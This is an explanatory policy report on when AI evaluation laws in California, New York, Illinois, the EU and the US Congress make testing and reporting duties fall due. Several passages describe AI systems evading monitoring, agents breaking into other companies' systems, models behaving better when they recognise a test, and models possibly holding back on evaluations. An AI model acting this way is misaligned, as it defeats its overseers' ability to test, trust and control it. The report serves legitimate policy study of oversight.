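# When an AI evaluation law takes effect on a model: release, fixed dates, incidents and findings of danger

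## What is a trigger in an AI evaluation law?

A trigger in an AI evaluation law is the event, date or decision that makes a company's duties under the law fall due. These laws require companies that build AI models to find out what harm the models could do and to give some account of the results. An evaluation is usually a set of tests, in which researchers check, for example, whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon or can break into a computer network unaided. Much of this testing began without a law requiring it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all have agreements under which a US government centre examines new models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Legislators who want to make testing compulsory have to decide when it is due.

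Lawmakers have mainly used four triggers: the release of a model, a date on the calendar, a reported incident, and an official finding that a model is dangerous. Most of the examples come from six laws and bills. Three are American state laws that share much of their wording: the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The fourth is the European Union's AI Act, together with its Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. The other two are bills in the US Congress: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938.

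### Whom the law covers

People often use "trigger" both for what brings a company under a law and for what determines when the company must act. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), tells clients that the Illinois obligations "are triggered once a company or its model crosses defined thresholds". Crossing a threshold brings the company under the law, but most of the duties take effect only when something else happens.

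The main coverage threshold is the computing power used in training. In California, New York and Illinois, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so the law can cover it months before the model is finished. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Only large frontier developers must meet the heavier duties.

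The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. It is also less rigid. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in its comparison of these laws that the European AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or apply the rules to one below it.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a spending test to the revenue test, measuring both over the preceding 36 months. A large frontier developer would have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would fall in the states' lighter tier but count as large under the FRONTIER Act. The Act would not count an established firm as large if it had $2 billion in yearly revenue but only $800 million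 in AI spending over the three years, though the states would put it in their heavier tier. S. 2938 uses the 10^26 threshold and has no revenue or spending test.

Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and it gets rougher as developers learn to train capable models with less of it, so it matters who can change the threshold. California SB 53 (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them. Of the six instruments, only the EU's lets officials cover a smaller model without new legislation. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that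 models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### What "catastrophic risk" means

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act build their duties around catastrophic risk, a phrase with a narrow statutory meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

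- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The FRONTIER Act differs slightly on the first item. It adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available".

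The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The single-incident rule probably excludes the most harm. If a model helped thousands of criminals steal $2 billion in separate small frauds, each fraud would be far below the threshold.

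European law is broader. The Code of Practice adds harmful manipulation to weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. CSIS points out that the EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage, with no minimum number of casualties. S. 2938 does not use the term. Its testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which range from loss of control to the erosion of healthy labour markets, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

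### The four triggers

Under a release trigger, a duty falls due when a developer makes a new or substantially changed model available to others. If a company opens a model to paying customers on 3 March, for example, SB 53 requires the company to have its transparency report online by that day. If the company had only given an outside laboratory access to the model for testing in February, nothing would have been due then, because the statute does not count access for development or evaluation as deployment.

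A fixed-date trigger starts a duty on a set date or repeats it at a set interval, whatever the developer is doing. For example, from 2028 a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, even in years when it releases nothing.

An incident trigger applies when a developer learns of a harmful or dangerous event that the law defines. Suppose engineers discover a model deceiving them to get around their monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In California, the company then has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

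The last kind of trigger is a danger finding, a formal determination by an official or a designated evaluator that a model poses a defined level of risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop using a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act are roughly similar, allowing the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and to demand its restriction or withdrawal. The three state laws have no comparable provision.

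Becoming covered by a law is sometimes also the trigger. In Illinois, a company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after the audit rule has begun gets 90 days, counted from when it qualifies, before the rule applies to it. The FRONTIER Act would allow the same 90 days.

### Five questions to ask of any trigger

Two laws can use the same trigger and still produce very different results. The differences tend to lie in the answers to five questions.

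1. What event counts? California treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a reportable incident only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. The FRONTIER Act would count any such theft.
2. Who notices it? Anyone can see a public release or read a calendar. An incident inside a company may be known only to its staff, so an incident trigger depends heavily on the developer's own monitoring and honesty.
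3. How long is the deadline, and what starts it? California allows 15 days from discovery of an incident. New York allows 72 hours, and the clock can start as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.
4. What must the developer do? It might have to run tests, or only fill in a form.
5. What follows a bad result? California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish a required report or for breaking its own safety rules. SB 53 gives the state no power to halt a model because its test results were alarming.

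### Testing, auditing, reporting and permission

The answers to the fourth question fall into four groups, and commentators regularly confuse them.

Testing examines the model itself. The EU AI Act directly requires developers to test models that it classes as posing systemic risk. S. 2938 would have the Department of Energy offer the tests, including attacks by teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals. The state laws require testing indirectly. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out its rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must then follow the framework and summarise the resulting assessments whenever it releases a model. METR reasons that this makes the assessments compulsory in practice, but the developer still chooses the tests.

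A compliance audit examines the developer's conduct. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, and does not have to test a model. If that reading is right, a company whose framework prescribed weak tests could pass as long as it ran and reported them. Published summaries of the law often miss this. The headline of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "third-party audits of AI models", and CSIS lists Illinois as having made third-party model evaluation mandatory. The statute calls for an "audit of compliance", which supports METR's narrower account. Researchers add to the confusion by using "audit" more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean both verifying a company's safety claims and evaluating its systems and practices, with deep access to confidential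 information.

Reporting is the lightest of the four, and the most common. Some reports are public, such as the transparency report at release. Others go privately to an agency. For example, large developers must send the three states summaries of the risk from internal use (a developer's use of a model in its own work) every three months. Some reporting duties are what remains of stronger proposals. According to CSIS, an early version of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, and so did SB 53 for a few weeks in the summer of 2025. Legislators removed the requirement from both, and large developers now only have to disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

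Permission means that a developer may not proceed until some condition is met. None of the six instruments requires an official to approve a model as safe before its release. S. 2938 comes closest. It would forbid release unless the developer takes part in the federal testing programme and gives the department the materials it requests, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model did badly in testing could apparently still release it. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and is closer to a company registration than to a safety licence.

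### The instruments and their dates

A law's starting date also affects which releases count. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its release duty applies when a developer deploys a model. On a plain reading, a model that was already on sale that day needs no transparency report unless its developer has since substantially changed it. The duty to report incidents still applies to that model.

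New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Senate bill since its referral in September 2025. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

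| Instrument | Release | Fixed date | Incident | Danger finding | Status, December 2026 | Effective dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Public report by the day of release | Internal-use summary every 3 months | Report within 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | None | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Public report by the day of release | Internal-use summary every 3 months; disclosure statement every 2 years | Report within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | None | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
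| SB 315 (Illinois) | Public report by the day of release | Yearly compliance audit; internal-use summary every 3 months; yearly disclosure statement | Report within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | None | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Report to the AI Office before the model enters the EU market | Outside evaluation at least every 6 months for the most capable models (Code) | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) | Commission can demand restriction or withdrawal | In force | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
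| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Public report by the day of release | Yearly compliance audit | Report to the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model | Bill in House committees | None yet; frameworks and first audits due a year after enactment |
| S. 2938 | No release without taking part in federal testing | None | None | None | Bill in Senate committee | None yet; testing programme due 90 days after enactment |

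## What must happen before or when a model is released?

Release duties range from publishing a document on launch day to completing a government assessment beforehand. California, New York and Illinois require publication. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers file a report with a regulator before release. The Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers to join a federal testing programme before launch, and China already requires an assessment and a filing for many public AI services. All of these duties depend on what counts as a release, and the definitions give developers considerable freedom to choose when the duties fall due.

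### Publishing a report on launch day

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments that its own framework requires, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The New York and Illinois duties are nearly the same. Many developers already published "system cards" describing a new model and its test results, and SB 53 accepts such a card if it contains the required information.

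The developer chooses the tests, so its framework might require a written virology quiz but no trial with human novices, and the report would then summarise the quiz. SB 53 sets no minimum testing period. The developer can also publish the report at the same time as it releases the product, which would give outsiders no chance to object before launch.

However, publication puts the company on record. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and METR notes that the law protects California employees who report such statements to the authorities. An engineer who knows that the tests went worse than the report suggests can therefore point to a specific statement in it.

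### Filing with a regulator first

The EU's Code of Practice sets an earlier deadline than California does. A developer that has signed the Code must send a model report to the European AI Office before placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market. According to METR, the report has to describe the model's architecture and capabilities, explain how the developer identified and reduced the risks, and justify the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. California does not require such a justification for individual models. But the European public may see less, because a signatory has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

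The Code also calls for outside evaluators for each new frontier model, with an exception discussed below. It recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. Their access may include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and a version with few safeguards, as far as the developer can provide these securely. With the version that has few safeguards, testers can find out what information the model can give about nerve agents, for example, even if the public version refuses to discuss them.

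The Code requires the developer to file, but not to wait for the AI Office to agree. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act.

### Joining a federal programme first: S. 2938

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill would allow developers to release a model only if they join the Department of Energy's testing programme and hand over the materials the department requests, which could include the model's code, training data and weights.

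Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), described a bill under which developers "submit product information" before deployment. MIRI, a nonprofit that works to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, also interprets the bill as a disclosure requirement in its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The bill is easily mistaken for a licensing system, however, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market.

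The text supports the milder readings. As printed by the U.S. Congress, the bill requires the programme to "offer" standardised and classified testing and to give each participant a formal report on the risks it finds. The bill does not make deployment depend on what the report says, define participation, or require tests to be finished, or even begun, before release. A developer could apparently enrol, hand over everything the department asked for, and release its model the following week while testing continued. Stricter rules might follow, because the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan with recommendations, including certification procedures and licensing requirements, but Congress would have to enact them separately.

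The dates in the bill also do not fit together well. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, but the ban on deployment would take effect immediately. Read literally, the bill would forbid new deployments for up to three months because developers would have no programme to participate in. Congress would presumably fix this before passing it.

MIRI's main complaint is that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use begins. MIRI is right that no disclosure is automatic at that stage, but the bill is somewhat stronger than MIRI suggests. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, and from then on the department can ask for its materials, though officials may not know what to ask for.

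The senators pressed for a vote on this bill in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, links their demand to the text of S. 2938 as introduced a year earlier. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Blumenthal urging support for a bill with the same Energy Department programme and the same definition of "adverse AI incidents". Hawley announced a separate bill that September on legal liability for AI agents. Senate negotiators were also working on a different draft, which would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

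### China's assessment before public launch

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required some providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. The requirement covers services offered to the public in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model but does not offer it to anyone in the country.

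Unlike S. 2938, the Chinese system includes something close to a pass mark. Under a technical standard from February 2024, providers must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. The questions mostly concern content involving political speech, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

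The regulator counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The total was 346 three months later. Another 105 applications went through a simpler local registration by the end of 2024, because they ran on models that had already been filed. Officials can evidently put a few hundred services a year through a compulsory check of this kind. The counts are little help in estimating how long a search for dangerous capabilities would take, since that requires scarcer experts and slower experiments.

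### What counts as a release

In SB 53, to "deploy" a frontier model means to let anyone outside the company use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. S. 2938 defines the term as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". In the EU, the duty applies when a model is first supplied on the European market, whether paid or free. The AI Act does not cover models used only for research, development or prototyping before then.

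A limited preview may count as deployment, depending on the law and how the model is used. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 40 companies and asks for feedback. This looks like deployment under SB 53 if the companies are using the model to run their businesses, but probably is not if they are mainly looking for faults in it. Although S. 2938 is meant to encourage testing, it has no exception for evaluation, so lending a model to an independent laboratory for safety testing might itself be a deployment under that bill.

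California's SB 53 has no minimum number of customers and no exemption for confidential contracts, so on a plain reading, a developer that supplied a model to a single bank under a non-disclosure agreement would have to publish a report. The developer could redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as those concerns allowed.

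Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download counts as release under all these definitions, and S. 2938 mentions it expressly. The timing of an evaluation matters most for these releases because the developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. If it finds a problem in a model that it runs on its own servers, it can add a filter or switch the model off. Users can also retrain downloaded weights to remove the safeguards, so launch-day tests of the model's refusals may be a poor guide to its behavior a month later.

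S. 2938 has a drafting problem with hosted models, which customers use over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The bill is presumably meant to cover them, since it refers to providing access. But a company could argue that the system never left its custody, and it would have good reason to try because the daily fine has no upper limit.

Updates are harder still, because SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version but does not define the phrase. Retraining a model to write working exploits for software flaws would presumably qualify and correcting its spelling would not, but much of what developers do lies between the two. Some of the largest gains involve no change to the weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as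 giving a model tools or better prompts. Most improved test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. It is unclear whether a company that connects an old model to powerful new tools has modified the model or only the product around it.

Under the Code of Practice, a signatory need not hire outside evaluators for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This exemption makes sense for a smaller, weaker version of a well-tested model. But the developer initially makes the comparison, and a new model can match its predecessor on the usual benchmarks while being worse in some way that nobody measured.

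### How a developer could avoid the duty

These definitions suggest several ways to delay a release duty or escape it:

- **Extend the preview.** The developer describes early access as evaluation, adds customers month by month, and publishes the report only when it announces general availability.
- **Divide an upgrade into small steps.** Ten updates might each seem minor when compared with the previous version, though the tenth is far more capable than the model in the last report.
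- **Release a smaller descendant.** A company can train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one that it keeps to itself. SB 53 counts the computing power used to train and modify the released model, and arguably not the power used to train its teacher, so the descendant might fall below 10^26 operations.
- **Change the order of markets.** The EU report is due when a model enters the European market. By then, Americans may have been using it for months.

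The labels companies give their models have already affected what they publish. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The company called the release "experimental" and said documentation would come with general availability, according to *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (Zeff, 2025). A card appeared about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. No American law required either company to publish a report. In California, a statutory definition would now make the "experimental" label largely irrelevant, but OpenAI's reason would still work if the model fell below the computing threshold.

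Legislators could close some of these gaps fairly easily. They could measure each update against the last version the developer assessed, rather than the last one it released, so that developers couldn't avoid assessment by splitting a large upgrade into small updates. A cap on the number of preview users or the length of a preview would address the first tactic. Both rules would still rely on developers to measure their own models honestly, and a low cap might discourage the cautious, staged releases that give outsiders time to find problems.

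### What the US government does voluntarily

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests new models by agreement with developers. It made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the newer agreements cover "pre-deployment evaluations and other research". They date from 5 May 2026 and also allow testing after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

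That same week, the White House was considering an executive order that could go much further, with options including a formal government review of new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the *New York Times*. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block a release. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

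On 2 June, President Trump signed a weaker order on reviewing AI models than the one first planned. His administration had called off a signing in May, and Trump said he worried about American companies' lead over China. The earlier version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final order gave it 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model.

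The order instead told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model they are developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using classified tests. Only skill at cyber operations counts, so a model that was exceptional at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework.

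The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Press summaries tend to describe them as a period before public release, which comes later. If those partners were due to receive a model on 1 April and the public on 1 June, the government could have access from 2 March, three months before the public. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would also be within the terms of the order. It would not have to postpone the launch if officials found something alarming.

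The law firm Ropes & Gray doubts that the scheme will remain fully optional. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), it warns clients that voluntary arrangements with broad participation tend to become expected practice, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. The firm adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how the framework works. Officials had finalised it by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House had still not published it on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*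 (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework exempts models with downloadable weights. If so, it leaves out the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. The article noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, though that gap may not last.

In August 2026 a group of senators also asked the administration what standards it uses to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026, published by Senator Gillibrand's office). They asked about limits on development, release, export and customer access, and argued that companies and their customers need to know the rules. This is one practical argument for a statute, even for people who dislike regulation, because a published release duty would at least be predictable.

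### Is release the right moment to test?

The main argument for testing before release is that harm from the public's use of a model can still be prevented at that point. A regulator also has the most leverage then, because the developer has spent heavily and wants to start selling. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for mandatory, independent evaluations. Its letter, circulated by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), said that recent incidents showed the need to examine models before deployment "both internally and externally". The request to examine models before internal deployment is a criticism of the release trigger, which does nothing about a model that causes harm while only its developer is using it.

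Opponents worry most about delay. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued that compulsory vetting would probably do little for security while significantly harming innovation and competition. Roll Call reported that Republican members at the September Senate hearing repeatedly raised the danger of falling behind China. The delay would depend on how long the review lasts and when it begins. If each review began only when the model was finished, a developer that ships a major model every four months would spend a quarter of its time waiting under a 30-day review, and three quarters under the abandoned 90-day version.

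Testers can avoid most of that wait by starting on an earlier version of the model, though the results may not hold for the released version. Five of the leading American developers already accept testing before release, so a short compulsory period would probably be little burden to them, though it might burden a new competitor more. If I were in the companies' position, I would be more worried about the power in S. 2938 to demand model weights, since each additional copy is another that could be stolen.

 

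Launch pressure can also weaken the tests. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, after allowing months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. A rule that requires a report by launch day but sets no minimum period of access would not prevent this, and could make a hurried test look official. The Code's 20 business days help, but they would have been too short to find the capabilities that GPT-4's testers found after two months.

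No fixed period of testing will catch everything, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. This is a reason to test again after release, which the CAISI agreements allow and the Code provides for through six-monthly evaluations. It is a weaker reason to skip the first test, because that test can still catch whatever is easy to find, and malicious users are likely to find the same things early.

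A newer difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when they were more aware of being evaluated. A model that recognises a pre-release test could therefore behave well throughout it and worse after release.

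This weakens some tests more than others. A model that solves a hard hacking exercise has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the exercise. A clean record on honesty or obedience is much less informative, and so is a failed exercise if the model might have been holding back. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning and internal activations, which is a good argument for the deep access that the Code describes. At the September hearing Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, asked Congress to require developers to preserve that written reasoning. He also wanted evaluators embedded in companies during development and internal use, so that their work would begin long before launch.

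## Are models examined while only their developer is using them?

A duty triggered by release can fall due months after a developer starts using a model. Developers use new models for their own research, coding and security before customers get access, and some models never reach customers. If a company starts using a model to write its training code in February and puts it on sale in July, its transparency report under SB 53 is due in July, and no report is due if the company keeps the model to itself.

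Staff may also be using a riskier version than customers will get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read private code, alter experimental code and launch training runs. The developer's own controls are then the main protection for everyone else. These controls can fail, as they did in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

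AI research is the internal use that causes most concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set March 2028 as the target for a "true automated AI researcher". A model with an unnoticed flaw might pass it on, for example by writing poor tests for its successor, before any outsider has examined either model.

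Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and S. 2938 as they stood in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law and before the FRONTIER Act. They found three gaps. The rules leave it unclear which internal uses they cover. Most assessments happen at set times, but a company can change an internal system every day. Officials also cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, because a system without customers produces no user reports or press coverage.

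### What the states receive

The state laws address internal use most explicitly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule arranged with the state, a large developer must send a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services. Because summaries are due on a schedule, a developer doesn't have to send an extra one when it starts using a new model. A developer that files on 31 March and gives a new model access to its codebase on 1 April would not have to send another summary until the end of June.

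Kwon and Casper point out that officials in California and New York get summaries rather than the underlying test data, and have no independent way to check those summaries. The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, could at least establish whether a company carried out the internal-use assessments it promised in its framework.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also come closer to having an internal-use trigger. They require a large developer's framework to provide for a review of its risk assessments when the developer decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. These measures can conflict, as ten researchers who let a model run experiments overnight may create more risk than 5,000 employees who use it to summarise meetings.

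Once a model is in use, the company decides by its own criteria which changes require a new disclosure. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it daily throughout February, so small changes add up unreported, as they can with released models.

The revenue test creates another gap, which matters more for internal use than for release. A well-funded independent laboratory that trained a very powerful model but sold nothing would not count as a large developer, so it would not have to provide summaries.

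### Does the EU AI Act apply before a model reaches the market?

Lawyers can argue either way about whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. The Act applies once a model enters the market, and it excludes research and prototyping. Taken alone, these two provisions seem to exempt such a model.

Kwon and Casper, drawing on work by Matteo Pistillo, reach a different conclusion. Under the Act, a company puts an AI system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its developer builds the model into a system and puts that system into service. A model connected to a company's code, tools and servers is presumably part of such a system. Kwon and Casper also read the research exemptions narrowly. One exemption covers systems built solely for scientific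 research, and they argue that speeding up the development of commercial models does not qualify.

Recital 97 also has an exception that helps the companies, for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices would easily fit the exception. A model that writes most of the training code for next year's product fits less well, though the company could argue that its engineers would otherwise have written it. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, so settling the point would probably take a court ruling or clear guidance from the Commission.

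Even if the Act applies, the AI Office may learn little. The Code asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, but it makes the detailed model report due when the model is placed on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore expect officials to receive mainly the developer's general safety framework, plus reports of any serious incidents. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which the detailed report should also be due.

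### What the federal bills would add

Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy could request materials from a developer that has released nothing, but Kwon and Casper think this is circular, because officials cannot send requests to a company they do not know is covered. They think a company could run a highly capable system internally for years, in breach of its duty to participate, and go undetected unless an employee reported it.

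The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover internal use more directly. It would require a large developer's framework to address the decision "whether to internally utilize" a model, without the qualifier "extensively". The bill also keeps the quarterly summaries, which would go to the Commerce Department.

For the very large developers, all the bill's assessment duties would apply to risks from internal use as well as from release. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a federal licence, would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months. It would also have to report within seven days if it became convinced, because of new information or new capabilities, that its earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer held. The seven-day deadline could apply while the model was still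 entirely internal.

However, no assessment is due when a new model starts internal work, so the IVO would have to notice the model through its continuing monitoring. A laboratory with no sales would also fall below the bill's revenue thresholds, no matter how much it spent, so the requirements for summaries and an IVO would not apply to it.

### Triggers based on capability and use

Kwon and Casper discuss several ways to start a duty without waiting for a launch. A law could disregard whether the company calls its work "research" or "deployment" and consider what the system does: whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A new assessment could fall due when:

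- tests show a dangerous capability, such as sophisticated deception or advanced skill in biology;
- the company gives the model a type of task that the law lists, or builds it into a new high-stakes application;
- incident reports show a pattern of worrying behaviour.

Kwon and Casper present these as options rather than recommendations, and they acknowledge the drawbacks. Companies might train models to pass the tests. Regulators would have to keep the criteria up to date and set sensible thresholds, and they would depend on companies to report uses that outsiders can't see. A mechanical threshold, such as the total computing power a company has used to run the model, would be easier to verify but might not track risk. For example, a model used for months to translate documents could cross it long before a model that rewrote the company's security software over a weekend.

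Capability triggers are also difficult to apply, because somebody must test the model to find out that a test is due. They would work best after a routine first screening. Triggers based on use seem more practical for AI research, because the company has to grant the model certain permissions. The company should know when it first allowed a model to launch training runs, and its systems probably recorded the date.

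### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has long supported compulsory risk assessments for commercially released models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Amodei now wants assessments required earlier, each time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. A federal agency or licensed outside body would check the company's work.

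Amodei's essay covers testing, embedded evaluators and government powers to block models. It also proposes a compulsory waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models. An agency could extend the period substantially. The wait is meant to prevent each generation of models from building the next without human understanding.

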